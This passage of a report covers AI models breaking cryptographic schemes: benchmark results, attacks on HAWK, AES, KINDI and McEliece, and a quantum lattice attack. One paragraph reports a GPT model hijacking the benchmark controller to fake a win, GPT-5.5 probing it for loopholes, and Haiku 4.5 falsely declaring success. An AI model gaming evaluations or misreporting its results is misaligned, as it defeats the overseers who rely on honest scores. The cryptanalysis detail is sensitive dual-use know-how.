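| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.5% | 17.1% | 8.6% | 7.7% | 6.7% | 29 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.5% | 19.3% | 11.4% | 8.5% | 7.4% | 31 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 85.7% | 35.7% | 23.6% | 16.9% | 8.9% | 61 |

In Tier 1, about 78 percent of each model's wins exploited flaws in the design, and the rest exploited bugs in the designers' code. Many of the design flaws were elementary. Several schemes left the message's length out of their tamper check, so two different messages could get the same check value. The hash function Khichidi-1 reduced its internal state to 32 bits, few enough that trying about 80,000 random inputs should produce two with the same hash.

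The full-strength column of Tier 2 is less alarming than it looks. Each model broke between 6 and 12 schemes. Together they broke 14 different ones, all of them rejected competition entries. Ten were broken through implementation flaws, such as a pointer error in Twister that made the code skip parts of the message. Two more, LIMA and DAGS, had specifications so loose that a programmer could follow them exactly and still write an insecure program. Only SpoC and KINDI had flaws in the design itself.

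The models mostly used textbook methods to break reduced versions of ciphers. Mythos 5 broke 38 easy versions by genuine cryptanalysis but only about eight hard ones, and the other models each broke roughly one hard version.

### The attacks on SpoC and KINDI

SpoC is an authenticated-encryption scheme submitted to NIST's competition for encryption on small devices. It loads a 128-bit key and a nonce (a number meant for one message only) into an internal state, then scrambles the state with a public procedure called a permutation. Anyone can run the permutation backward, so SpoC is secure only while part of the state stays hidden.

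SpoC-128 skips an early permutation when a message is empty and no other data accompanies it. The attacker asks for two encryptions with chosen nonces, one of an empty message and one of a single block. Together, the replies reveal the entire state after one permutation, and the attacker runs that permutation backward to get the key. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 each found this attack. Earlier published attacks worked only on weakened versions of SpoC or needed a great deal of data to break its 64-bit variant. People may have missed this simple flaw because they concentrated on the permutation instead of the handling of empty messages.

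KINDI is a lattice-based key-encapsulation scheme. Such schemes have to withstand an attacker who sends slightly altered ciphertexts and watches how the recipient's computer reacts. The standard defense is to re-encrypt the decrypted result and reject the received ciphertext if it doesn't match the new one, but this takes extra time. KINDI's designers left out this check because they had a proof that only one ciphertext could decrypt to any given key.

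Mythos 5 found that KINDI's published security proof was wrong. Small changes to a ciphertext can leave the resulting key the same, and whether a particular change does so depends on the recipient's private key, so an attacker who tries enough changes can work out the private key. Mike Ounsworth's view that AI would leave existing security proofs intact remains plausible for proofs that many people have checked, but a published proof can contain a mistake that an AI model is the first to find, as KINDI's did.

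### Recall or rediscovery

The models' training data includes many cryptography papers, and every scheme in Tier 1 has a published break. Fluri and colleagues therefore read the models' working logs to see where each attack came from. The instructions forbade looking up a scheme or its attacks online, and they found no such searches. But some models clearly recalled material from training. On FEAL-4, a classic teaching example, Mythos 5 named the exploitable pattern before writing any code. GPT-5.5 apparently did not recognize the cipher and broke it by translating it into equations for a general-purpose solver.

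The instructions also told models not to recall solutions, which makes the audit harder to interpret. On one task, Mythos 5 noted that known attacks existed but that it "must work from first principles". A model given this instruction could present a remembered attack as a new derivation.

A test using AIMer, a Korean signature scheme, was cleaner because researchers published an efficient attack on the scheme's core in May 2026, after the reported training cutoff of every model tested. The attack works when someone misuses the scheme by combining one secret with many different public values, and it gets harder as the number of values falls. The published method can succeed with only 11 values in about 33 hours. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 succeeded with about 256 values available. Mythos 5 and the older Opus 4.7 succeeded with 150 and with 25, and no model succeeded with 15 or 11.

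None of the models reproduced the published method. They used more elementary algebra, and the two that succeeded with 25 values also combined pairs of equations so that the secret canceled out, a trick the human researchers had not used. This is good evidence that the models worked out the attack themselves, though they fell well short of the best human result. Opus 4.7 failed in a much easier setting, with about 256 values, because it recalled discouraging estimates from the literature of the computation needed and abandoned an approach that worked for Opus 4.8.

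Fluri and colleagues also reran Tier 1 with the published attack on each scheme placed in the model's folder. The number of schemes broken rose from 36 to 45 for Opus 4.8, but only from 42 to 44 for Mythos 5. In almost half of the tasks that models solved in the rerun, they never opened the document describing the attack.

### Why models fail

On most unsolved Tier 1 tasks, the model found the right weakness but ran out of time before it could write working code to exploit it. Often it gave the equations to a general-purpose solver that never finished. In other cases, it tried to recover a key when a simple forgery would have solved the task.

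When Mythos 5 had sixteen hours per task instead of two, it broke 47 of the 49 Tier 1 schemes, up from 42. These included SIKE, which no model had broken in two hours and which Mythos 5 broke after 8.9 hours using the known 2022 attack. In Tier 2, the number of schemes broken in some version rose from 61 to 75. The longer runs succeeded in 57 Tier 2 cases where the shorter runs had failed, and in about 49 of those the shorter run had already found the weakness. The nine additional full-strength breaks mostly exploited implementation flaws, so the extra time did little against sound designs.

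When some models could not break the cryptography, they looked for other ways to win the game. GPT-5.5 sent hundreds of scripted sessions to the controller to look for loopholes. In an earlier version of the benchmark, a GPT model hijacked the controller and created a fake one that reported a win, and the verifier accepted the result. Opus 4.8 more often built its own copy of the scheme, tried a real attack on it, and reported that it had failed.

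Claude models have quickly become better at breaking ciphers, going from nine schemes to 42 in under a year. Sonnet 4.5 broke nine of the Tier 1 schemes and Haiku 4.5 broke none, both models dating from autumn 2025. Haiku 4.5 often submitted a key made entirely of zeros or declared success. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that a year earlier language models could not break even the most basic ciphers. This is a slight exaggeration, given Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success with the Caesar cipher.

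### What the scores cannot show

A model can score high on Tier 1 and still be far from threatening deployed cryptography. Of the 47 NIST candidates in that tier, only SIKE got past the second round of its competition. Many of the schemes also received little attention after NIST rejected them, so a new flaw in one of them is less surprising than a flaw in AES would be.

Reducing a scheme can also introduce a flaw that the original didn't have. In one reduced version of Twister, the hash function ignored the last part of the message, so finding two inputs with the same hash was trivial. Each model had eight or nine breaks of this kind. Fluri and colleagues list them separately from genuine cryptanalysis but include them in the headline counts of 24 to 61 schemes.

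The benchmark also misses theoretical breaks, because the verifier can check an attack only by running it. The best attack on seven-round AES needs about 2^99 steps. A model that cut this to 2^90 would score nothing, even though that would be a real advance in cryptanalysis. Fluri and colleagues suggest that models could instead submit formal proofs for a computer to check. If every model fails on a full-strength scheme, nobody can tell whether the models were too weak or no practical attack exists.

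Schneier (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*, calls the results early but worth watching. He writes that Anthropic used the benchmark to find Claude's attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and seven-round AES. But according to Anthropic, the attacks came from separate, much longer projects. The two-hour scores therefore probably understate what a determined user could achieve with the same models.

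### Later models

Safeguards can block outsiders from testing the newest models. Fluri and colleagues could not evaluate GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 for this reason, and they could test Mythos 5 only because they were collaborating with Anthropic.

MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, ran an unreleased model on Tier 2 in the same set-up and published results on November 20, 2026. The five earlier models had found only two design flaws in full-strength schemes. MiniMax describes practical breaks of four more designs, all of them NIST candidates that never became standards:

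- For the hash function Waterfall-256, which had only a theoretical break, the model found two inputs with the same hash in 0.045 seconds.
- Earlier models had beaten the hash function Blender-256 only through bugs in its code. MiniMax's model also broke the design, in at most 2.3 seconds.
- For LOCKER, a key-encapsulation scheme, the model reduced the grid of numbers that an attacker must process from 42 petabytes to 58 megabytes. It then recovered the shared secret in two seconds.
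- For the related scheme ROLLO-I-128, it computed a working private key from the public key in about six seconds.

The model had first patched bugs in the reference code for LOCKER and ROLLO-I, so these two attacks did not depend on programming mistakes. It also found more than a dozen new implementation flaws in other schemes. In the signature scheme DRS, a programmer had typed one "&" where the code needed two, which let anyone with the public key forge a signature in less than a second.

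## AI-found attacks on proposed and weakened ciphers

The benchmark runs lasted hours and mostly exposed flaws in schemes that NIST had already rejected. On July 28, 2026, Anthropic published attacks on more serious targets, which came from much longer projects. The targets were HAWK, a signature scheme that was still a candidate for a US standard, and a shortened version of AES. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had not released to the general public, found the attacks.

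### The puzzle behind HAWK

HAWK is a post-quantum signature scheme first published in 2022. Saarinen (2026), in *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, lists its advantages, including fast signing, 555-byte signatures and no need for floating-point arithmetic. On May 14, 2026, after 18 months of evaluation, NIST advanced HAWK to the third round of its selection process for additional signature schemes (*Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026). Of the nine candidates that advanced, only HAWK is based on lattices, according to The Hacker News (2026).

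A simple version of the puzzle that protects a HAWK key uses the grid of points on a flat sheet that have whole-number coordinates. The key's owner secretly picks two vectors, such as (2, 1) and (1, 1), that together can reach every point on the grid. The owner publishes only their squared lengths, 5 and 2, and their dot product, 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3. Anyone who finds two whole-number vectors with the same three values, such as (1, 2) and (1, 1), can sign in the owner's name.

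Cryptographers call this the lattice isomorphism problem. Two lattices are isomorphic if some rotation or reflection turns one into the other. The published numbers describe the ordinary square grid after an unknown rotation, which the attacker has to undo. Trial and error works quickly in two dimensions, but HAWK-512, the smaller of the two versions meant for real use, uses 1,024.

### The hidden symmetry

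An automorphism is a rotation or reflection that maps a lattice onto itself. For example, swapping the two coordinates of every point leaves the square grid unchanged. The grid has many such symmetries, all obvious to anyone who can see the coordinates. An attacker can't see the coordinates and has to express a symmetry in terms of the two unknown vectors, b₁ and b₂.

In the example, the swap fixes b₂ and sends b₁ to 3b₂ − b₁. The attacker can confirm that it preserves every length and angle using only the numbers 5, 2 and 3. The swap also fixes the other multiples of b₂, which lie on the diagonal. Together these points form a one-dimensional lattice, which is easier to search than the original two-dimensional one.

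*HAWK: Having Automorphisms Weakens Key* (van Gent and Pulles, 2025) proved that the same thing would happen at full size. A few automorphisms of HAWK's lattice follow directly from its algebra and do not help an attacker. Knowing any other would let an attacker reduce key recovery to a problem with at most half the dimensions, which would halve the number of security bits. Nobody knew how to find such an automorphism from a HAWK public key.

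Claude found a way. HAWK's keys consist of polynomials in a number ζ, and replacing ζ with −ζ flips the sign of every odd power while keeping the arithmetic consistent. Earlier attacks on this family of problems had used a different swap, complex conjugation. Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, set out the attack on HAWK-n, whose lattice has 2n dimensions:

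1. Let V be the matrix that turns the secret key into its sign-flipped version. The attacker knows neither the key nor V, but V satisfies linear equations whose coefficients come from the public key. The whole-number solutions form a new lattice with only n dimensions, and V is one of its shortest vectors.
2. The attacker searches that lattice for its shortest vectors. Because the lattice is nearly a square grid, an adapted version of an algorithm by Léo Ducas can do this while handling at most n/2 + 1 dimensions at a time.
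3. V supplies the missing automorphism. The points it leaves fixed form an n-dimensional square grid, and the shortest vectors of that grid give a key that signs as well as the original.

### What the attack saves

Nearly all the work lies in the searches for short vectors, whose cost grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

| Version | Dimensions per search, before and after | Cost before | Cost after | Heuristic estimate after |
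|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 211, 129 | 2^64 | 2^38 | none given |
| HAWK-512 | 452, 257 | 2^150 | 2^108 | 2^81 |
| HAWK-1024 | 940, 513 | 2^288 | 2^182 | 2^147 |

At a billion steps a second, 2^64 steps take about 585 years and 2^38 take under five minutes. But HAWK-256 is a weakened version that the designers offered as a target. These two figures also use a rougher measure than the other rows, and by that measure *HAWK-n Key Recovery* puts the old attack at 2^62 steps, or about 146 years. The real attack took longer than five minutes, averaging three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server according to Хакер's *ИИ-модель Mythos обнаружила недостаток в постквантовом алгоритме HAWK* (2026), a Russian magazine report. The 2^38 figure counts abstract steps in a single search and leaves out the time spent moving data in and out of memory.

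HAWK-512 remains out of reach. A machine doing a billion steps a second would need about 10^16 years for the proven bound of 2^108 steps. The heuristic figure of 2^81 steps leaves a smaller margin, since a million such machines could finish in about 77 years. The heuristic figure fits Anthropic's statement that the attack cuts HAWK's key strength in half, whereas the proven bound removes only 28 percent of HAWK-512's security bits.

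The attack does not work on Falcon, a related signature scheme that NIST is standardizing. Some other choices of number system would also have protected HAWK from it.

### From discovery to withdrawal

Finding, developing and checking the HAWK attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's usage prices. Several copies of Claude worked together in a sealed environment with access to mathematical software and published papers. One copy dismissed the key idea as infeasible. Another pursued it, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed that it worked.

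The person in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice such as how to keep track of ideas. Straznickas and Weis say they mainly directed, organized and verified the AI's work. They also thank the HAWK team for helping to credit earlier researchers properly, which they say AI assistance makes harder.

Anthropic had sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June. The designers withdrew HAWK on July 29, the day after publication. According to Хакер, they reasoned that doubling the parameters would restore security but leave HAWK unable to compete, because its main selling point was efficiency.

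### Rival attacks on HAWK

On June 25, Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues (2026) proposed an attack in *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* that would run in polynomial time if four unproven assumptions held. Saarinen spent two days programming it with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, using perhaps a few hundred prompts. The attack needs a randomly generated object to have a special property, which it had in 17 of 2,467 trials at dimension 8 and none of 51 at dimension 16. A quantity that governs the number of attempts rose about 360-fold when the dimension doubled, but the claimed running time allowed only about an eightfold rise, so one of the assumptions was false.

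Hengyi Luo then announced an attack that GPT-5.6 had produced with little human guidance. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), the anonymous preprint was dated July 17, and Luo later claimed authorship on NIST's forum. Luo's method must search 3n/4 + 1 dimensions, which is 385 for HAWK-512, compared with 257 for Anthropic's. On July 30, *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk* (Mureau and Pellet-Mary, 2026) reached the same 3n/4 + 1 by a different method.

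HAWK would probably have lost much of its security margin in 2026 even without Claude, because Van Gent and Pulles had described the missing piece and NIST had publicly asked for more scrutiny of this assumption. Claude's attack came sooner and was stronger. Cong Ling, whose group wrote the failed June paper, told the forum that AI had "beaten humans at cryptanalysis".

### Seven rounds of AES

Anthropic's other main result extends a "meet-in-the-middle" attack. Suppose somebody encrypts a message twice, using two different 56-bit keys. Trying every pair of keys would take 2^112 attempts. An attacker who has the message and its final encrypted form can instead encrypt the message under all 2^56 possible first keys and store the results in a table. The attacker then decrypts the final form under each possible second key and looks for a match in the table. This takes about 2^57 operations but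 requires enormous storage.

The attack on seven-round AES-128 also trades memory for time. The attacker lists the fingerprints that the middle rounds can produce, guesses the parts of the key that the outer rounds use, undoes those rounds, and checks whether the result is on the list. The best earlier version, from 2013, required guessing nine bytes of key material. Claude devised a fingerprint that stays the same for all 256 values of one of those bytes, so the attacker no longer has to guess that byte.

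If a simpler cipher adds the same unknown number to every entry in a list, an attacker can compare the differences between entries, which do not depend on that number. AES distorts its data in a more complicated way, so Claude's fingerprint, which it named the Möbius Bridge, required more complex algebra. At first, computing each fingerprint took about 2^19 table lookups, more than using it saved. Further shortcuts reduced this to about 2^8.6.

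The estimated running time fell from 2^99 to between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4, making the attack 200 to 800 times faster. But it still needs 2^105 chosen blocks, which would take the victim more than 10^15 years to encrypt at a billion blocks a second. A second version of the attack balances time against data and lowers the overall cost from 2^99 to 2^96.3. This improvement, a factor of about 6.5, is a fairer measure of the advance.

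Nobody can run even the improved attack on seven-round AES. According to Хакер, the researchers recovered a complete key only from a miniature AES-like cipher with a 24-bit key. For seven-round AES, they measured separate stages and extrapolated. The Johns Hopkins cryptographer Matthew Green therefore doubts how real the speedup is.

Full AES-128 has three more rounds. The attack works only if the middle rounds can produce few enough fingerprints to list. Any extra round either lengthens the list or requires more key guesses, and both soon take more work than trying all 2^128 keys. The best known attack on all ten rounds is only about four times faster than brute force.

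Claude initially resisted attempting this problem, reporting that there was nothing easy to find in the most studied block cipher in existence. After the researcher told it that models give up too readily, Claude redesigned its working setup to look for new ideas. Over the next three days it received three substantive prompts, which mainly told it not to settle for easy results or switch to another cipher. Claude produced the Möbius Bridge three days after the last of these prompts. The project used a billion output tokens and, like the HAWK work, cost about $100,000.

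### LEA and Serpent

LEA is a 24-round cipher for low-power devices and part of an international standard. The best published attack on 13 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of messages and 2^86 steps. Anthropic reported that Claude's attack needs fewer than 2^30 encrypted messages, about 17 gigabytes, and finishes in under an hour on a desktop computer.

This is a much larger advance than the one on AES, and anyone with the program could test it on a fresh random key. But in July Anthropic was still working out how much data the attack needs, why it works less well on some keys, and whether it extends to 14 rounds. The full cipher has eleven more rounds than the attack covers. Claude also found a practical attack on six of the 32 rounds of Serpent; the published attack needed more than 2^70 message pairs and 2^90 decryptions. Gains against the stream cipher Salsa20 and the hash functions Poseidon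 and SHA-1 were all less than tenfold.

### The August attack on McEliece

McEliece encryption uses an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy to data so that a receiver can correct errors. The sender encodes a message with the recipient's public key and deliberately adds errors. The recipient knows a hidden algebraic structure in the code that makes the errors easy to remove. The code is supposed to look random to everyone else, and nobody knows a fast way to correct errors in a random code.

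In *Quasipolynomial Cryptanalysis of the McEliece Cryptosystem* (August 2026), Ghoshal, Ishai and colleagues found an efficient way to tell a McEliece code from a random one. The public key is a grid of bits. Their program sets one column aside, finds polynomials that equal zero, in a strong sense, at all the other columns, and tests them on the missing column. The code's hidden structure forces the polynomials to equal zero there too, while for a random grid they often do not.

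The security consultant Marin Ivezic (2026) reports in *A New Classic McEliece Distinguisher Undercuts Generic Decoding* that the new test takes an estimated 2^114 to 2^124 operations across the five versions of Classic McEliece, the modern form of the scheme. Decrypting a message by the best general method takes 2^151 to 2^287 operations. The new test also needs 13 to 380 exabytes of storage.

AI played a smaller part here than in the HAWK attack. Ghoshal and colleagues say they reached the main results by trial and error, without AI, after failing to build a system for private database searches. They then used OpenAI's Codex to check the results, draft some of the proofs, write code for experiments and improve the efficiency figures.

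Distinguishing a public key from random data does not by itself break the key. In response to an earlier test of this kind, the Classic McEliece Team (2024) said that its security claims do not depend on keys looking random. The team could also point out then that such tests took more computation than ordinary decryption, but Ivezic notes that this defense no longer holds. The original paper extends the method to decrypting messages, though only under unproven assumptions, and its test cases were too small to represent the real scheme.

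The argument soon moved on to private-key recovery, for which Kirill Vedenev submitted a method on August 20. Within a week, *An Algebraic-Geometry Lower Bound against the ePrint:2026/1747 McEliece Key-Recovery Attack* (Apon, 2026) answered that the method counted overlapping equations as independent and would need more than 2^1500 operations against the largest version. Vedenev then changed the method. The November revision of *Extending Distinguishing to Key Recovery for Subfield Subcodes of GRS codes* (Vedenev, 2026) puts the work at about 2^90 to 2^101 operations and states that Apon's objections no longer apply.

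Saarinen (2026) estimates in *Bit Operation Cost of "Holdout" Key-Recovery Attacks Against Classic McEliece* that a related attack would take 2^127 to 2^145 bit operations and roughly 350 terabytes to 77 petabytes of storage. Both sets of estimates rest on assumptions and leave out the work of accessing memory. Yet in June the Classic McEliece Team's *Notes on recent speculation that a mceliece348864 key-recovery attack* (2026) still discussed a figure of 2^610 for the smallest version. If the newer estimates hold, Classic McEliece is broken in theory, but nobody has recovered a full-size key.

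AI had a more direct role in attacks on smaller McEliece challenge keys. Through experiments with AI, Saarinen found HOVER, a faster variant of a key-recovery attack by Tobias Hemmert of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. *HOVER* (Saarinen, 2026) replaces Hemmert's slow search for hidden directions with linear algebra. The attack solved the TII-252 challenge in just over six minutes on a laptop. When the prize contest closed in 2024, the highest-numbered challenge anyone had solved was TII-83. The challenge numbers overstate the difficulty because they measure the work needed for a crude brute-force search. HOVER is also suited to special settings that Classic McEliece does not use.

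### The burden of checking

Claude took about a week to produce the AES attack. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct, and Anthropic's staff spent several hundred hours learning the necessary cryptography. They were not specialists, so experts might have been faster, but few have several weeks to check each new claim. The $100,000 cost excludes this labor and any projects that found nothing.

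The HAWK attack was far easier to check, because anyone can run the code on a new HAWK-256 key and see whether the recovered key produces valid signatures. Green argues that checking is now the bottleneck, since models produce convincing but wrong results even more readily than correct ones. A formal proof in Lean helps, but a person still has to confirm that it proves the right theorem.

On NIST's forum, Saarinen proposed that every AI-assisted attack come with either a machine-checkable proof or a working demonstration on a smaller target. Apon wanted an agreed standard for judging such claims before they overwhelm human reviewers. AI can do some of the reviewing, and it helped Saarinen test the June attack on HAWK in two days. But much work remains, as in the dispute over McEliece, where three specialists published estimates for closely related attacks that ranged from 2^90 to more than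 2^1500.

### Finding flaws before deployment

Green considers the HAWK result very meaningful and the AES result a small increment. Neither needed fundamentally new mathematics. Claude combined known tools more thoroughly than people had. Green expects this approach to be more productive against public-key schemes, partly because few people have studied the underlying problems in depth.

Green nonetheless calls the timing ideal. The world is replacing its public-key cryptography anyway, and a flaw found during a competition, as SIKE's was, eliminates a candidate without harming users. After Anthropic's later work on lattices, Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT made a similar case in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), saying that only attacks by people with the best AI models would make cryptography more trustworthy.

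This is persuasive for schemes still under public review, but McEliece was already past that stage. It became part of an international standard in June 2026, two months before the attack, and the VPN company Mullvad has used it by default in its desktop software since January 2025. Mullvad combines it with ML-KEM, so an attacker would have to break both.

Many other ciphers never go through a public competition, including private designs that manufacturers put into industrial equipment and national algorithms that few outsiders have examined. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* argues that these systems are the most at risk now that an attack can take about $100,000 and a week of computing. There is no competition to which someone who finds a flaw can report it, and some of the devices cannot accept a new cipher.

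## The 2026 quantum attack on structured lattices

A flaw in ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the two US standards built on structured lattices, could also now harm users. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice problems, all based on findings by an internal Claude model. The main paper describes a quantum attack on the type of problem behind both standards. The attack advances the theory but is currently useless against either standard because of how lattice schemes work.

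### Learning with errors

Both standards rest on versions of learning with errors, a problem Oded Regev introduced in 2005. The task is to recover secret numbers from slightly wrong equations. In a toy version, somebody picks two secret numbers, x and y, and publishes four equations. All the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 17.

- 2x + 7y ≈ 8
- 11x + 4y ≈ 1
- 13x + y ≈ 9
- 6x + 9y ≈ 12

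Each right-hand side may be off by 1 in either direction. If they were all exact, anyone could find x and y from two of the equations with school algebra. Solving the first two as they stand gives x = 9 and y = 1, but those values make the left side of the third 16, when it should be about 9. Solving the equations involves multiplying them by various numbers and subtracting, which magnifies the small errors.

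An attacker can get around this by guessing the errors. The first two equations allow nine combinations of errors, and only one of the nine resulting answers, x = 3 and y = 5, also fits the other two equations. But every extra unknown triples the number of combinations. The smallest version of ML-KEM has 512 unknowns, so there would be at least 3^512 combinations, or about 2^811. Much faster attacks exist, but they would still take far too long.

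The four equations can serve as a public key. To send one bit, the sender adds up a random selection of them. Adding the first and last gives 8x + 16y ≈ 3. For a 0, the sender leaves the 3 unchanged, and for a 1, adds 8, about half of 17, to make 11. The recipient knows x and y, calculates that 8x + 16y leaves a remainder of 2, and subtracts this from 11 to get 9. That is much closer to 8 than to 0, so the bit was a 1. At full size, somebody who doesn't know the secret can't tell whether the sender added anything.

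Each choice of x and y gives a list of four left-hand values, one from each equation. These lists, along with every list that differs from them by multiples of 17, form a lattice in four dimensions. The true secret gives the lattice point (7, 2, 10, 12). The published numbers, (8, 1, 9, 12), are not on the lattice but are very close to that point. Recovering the secret therefore means finding the lattice point nearest to the published numbers, which is easy in four dimensions and very hard in several hundred.

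### How structure saves space

With 512 unknowns, a plain version of the scheme needs about 512 equations with 512 coefficients each, or 262,144 numbers. The ring version treats the secret as a polynomial, which lets it derive many equations from each set of coefficients. With two unknowns, for example, the secret is x + yz, with the rule that z² = −1. Multiplying it by 2 + 7z gives (2x − 7y) + (7x + 2y)z, so the numbers 2 and 7 produce two equations that would require four coefficients in a plain scheme. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use polynomials with 256 terms and the rule z^256 = −1, so 256 numbers replace 65,536.

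Mathematicians call this number system a power-of-two cyclotomic ring, because 256 is a power of two. Theorists first defined the ring problem in a form that is awkward to program, and converting it to the practical form usually stretches the errors more in some directions than in others. Power-of-two rings are convenient because the errors stay evenly spread, as described in the slides *Ring-LWE, Ideal Lattices and Class Numbers*.

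The standards use a module version, which arranges several polynomials in a small grid. ML-KEM-512 has a two-by-two grid, and the larger versions have three-by-three and four-by-four grids. The rank is the number of polynomials in the secret. The four polynomials in ML-KEM-512's grid have 256 terms each, so it needs 1,024 coefficients instead of 262,144.

Public keys shrink by less than this, because an unstructured scheme can also send a short random seed from which the other computer generates the coefficients. An ML-KEM-512 key takes 800 bytes, while a key for FrodoKEM-640, which is unstructured and meant to be about as strong, takes 9,616. Structured lattices still need more data than older methods. Patton and Schwabe put the traffic needed to agree a key at 2,272 bytes for ML-KEM-768, compared with 64 for a modern elliptic curve.

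The saving introduces a symmetry. Multiplying any lattice point by z gives another lattice point at the same distance from the origin. Unstructured lattices lack this symmetry, and cryptographers have long worried that attackers might exploit it, as Claude exploited a hidden symmetry in HAWK.

Until recently, the designers of Kyber, the scheme that became ML-KEM, had a good answer to that worry. They said that the best known attacks made no use of the structure. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein, a persistent critic of structured lattices, quotes this statement on the cr.yp.to blog (2026) but was not reassured by it. In a 2012 paper, Lyubashevsky, Peikert and Regev proved that the ring problem is hard if the worst cases of certain problems on "ideal" lattices, those of rank one, are hard. Bernstein replies that no expert would now rely on ideal lattices. His criticism removes a reason for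 confidence in the ring problem but does not supply an attack on it, because the proof shows only that anyone who can solve the ring problem can also solve the ideal-lattice problems. Nobody has shown the reverse.

### Earlier quantum attempts

Researchers had been looking for a quantum attack on lattices for more than 20 years. Much of this work concerned the dihedral coset problem, because Regev showed that a good enough solution to it would also solve learning with errors. The solver receives many quantum registers, each holding two numbers at once. The first number is chosen at random for each register, and the second is the first plus the same secret shift. Reading a register reveals only one of its two numbers, which on its own gives no information about the shift.

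In 2005 Greg Kuperberg found a quantum algorithm that solves this problem in less than exponential time. But for n unknowns, the translation from learning with errors produces a shift roughly n² bits long, and at that length the algorithm has no advantage over an ordinary computer. *A Quasi-polynomial Time Algorithm for the Extrapolated Dihedral Coset Problem* (Bai, Jangir and colleagues, 2025) presents a much faster method for a variant in which each register holds a longer series of numbers. That method needs far more registers than the translation can supply, so it doesn't break learning with errors either.

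Two stronger claims failed. One was Yilei Chen's April 2024 claim of a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for lattice problems. Schneier (2024), in *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique*, relayed a warning that similar earlier algorithms had proved wrong or worked only in simple special cases. Within days, two researchers independently found an error in Chen's algorithm. Its ninth step assumed that a quantum wave function repeated at regular intervals, which it did not (Schneier, 2024, *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis*).

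In August 2026, Daniel Simon of Amazon Web Services posted a draft that claimed to solve the dihedral coset problem in polynomial time. *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?* (fprox, 2026) describes such a solution as one of cryptography's holy grails. About two weeks later, according to the security company Keyfactor, Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry proved that Simon's argument could not lead to an efficient solution. Simon revised the draft in October, but Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry have not withdrawn their proof.

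### What the new algorithm solves

Anthropic's main paper gives quantum algorithms for two families of lattices. The first is integral lattices, in which the dot product of any two points is a whole number, as on an ordinary square grid. The second is "module lattices of small rank over power-of-two cyclotomic rings", which are small grids of polynomials like those in ML-KEM.

A panel of outside experts, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), examined the work before publication. According to its statement, quoted at length in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the algorithm attacks certain module-lattice problems, including some versions of ring and module learning with errors. It does not apply to RSA or elliptic curves. Thoughtworks' *Anthropic's cryptography papers* (2026) adds that AI appears to have helped connect ideas from previously separate areas of mathematics.

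The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. A polynomial-time algorithm takes n^c steps, which equals 2^(c × log₂ n). In a quasi-polynomial algorithm, the exponent is a fixed power of the logarithm, such as (log₂ n)^3. In an exponential algorithm, the exponent is proportional to n, which eventually becomes far larger than any power of its logarithm. In Anthropic's result, n is the number of terms in each polynomial, and the rank stays small.

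### The three companion papers

The other papers concern more general questions about lattices. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, the collection shows how solving one lattice problem can help solve another, and it refines estimates of how well existing techniques work. Cryptographers use such links in their security proofs. The Russian report *Anthropic действительно совершили прорыв в криптографии, но это не взлом RSA* (2026) says the three papers strengthen the theoretical case for schemes based on unstructured lattices.

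Some of the reassurance comes from failed searches for attacks. Anthropic says that its models found no better attack using an ordinary computer on any mainstream lattice scheme, and no better quantum attack on the unstructured ones. CIRG calls the findings as a whole meaningful evidence for unstructured lattices. How much a failed search shows depends on the effort put into it, so CIRG has asked AI companies to disclose what they tried, which systems withstood attack and how much work they put into each.

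IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026) mentions separate recent attacks on structured lattices that run in slightly less than exponential time on classical computers. These attacks build on OpenAI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture about satisfiability that had survived October's results on 3SUM and shortest paths.

### What the Lean proof settles

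Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that Anthropic published a version of the main claims in Lean 4. AI also helped write this code, according to Gigazine's *Anthropicが未公開のClaudeで次世代暗号技術の安全性に疑問を投げかける数学的な研究成果を発表* (2026), but the checking does not depend on who wrote the proof. A small program called the kernel tests every step against basic axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

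A formal proof is especially useful for a quantum algorithm because it can be checked without a quantum computer. Keegan Ryan of the security firm Trail of Bits told The Wall Street Journal that such findings are hard to verify because the machines they target don't exist yet, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. Nobody can run the algorithm to see whether it recovers a key. A proof checker would reject a step like Chen's ninth unless it came with a proof that the wave function was periodic.

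Lean can't show that a theorem matters for security, though, a point Knodel (2026) makes about the Anthropic papers in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*. A theorem may correctly state that the running time is quasi-polynomial in n and still leave open whether keys of the size people use are in danger. Answering that requires estimating how many operations the attack takes at that size.

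### Why a faster algorithm can be slower

An algorithm is asymptotically faster than another if it takes less time for every sufficiently large n, but "sufficiently large" can be far beyond any size used in practice. The table compares two running times invented for illustration, neither of which describes a real attack. The first is quasi-polynomial, 2^((log₂ n)^3), and the second is exponential, 2^(0.3n).

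| n | Invented quasi-polynomial cost | Invented exponential cost |
|---|---|---|
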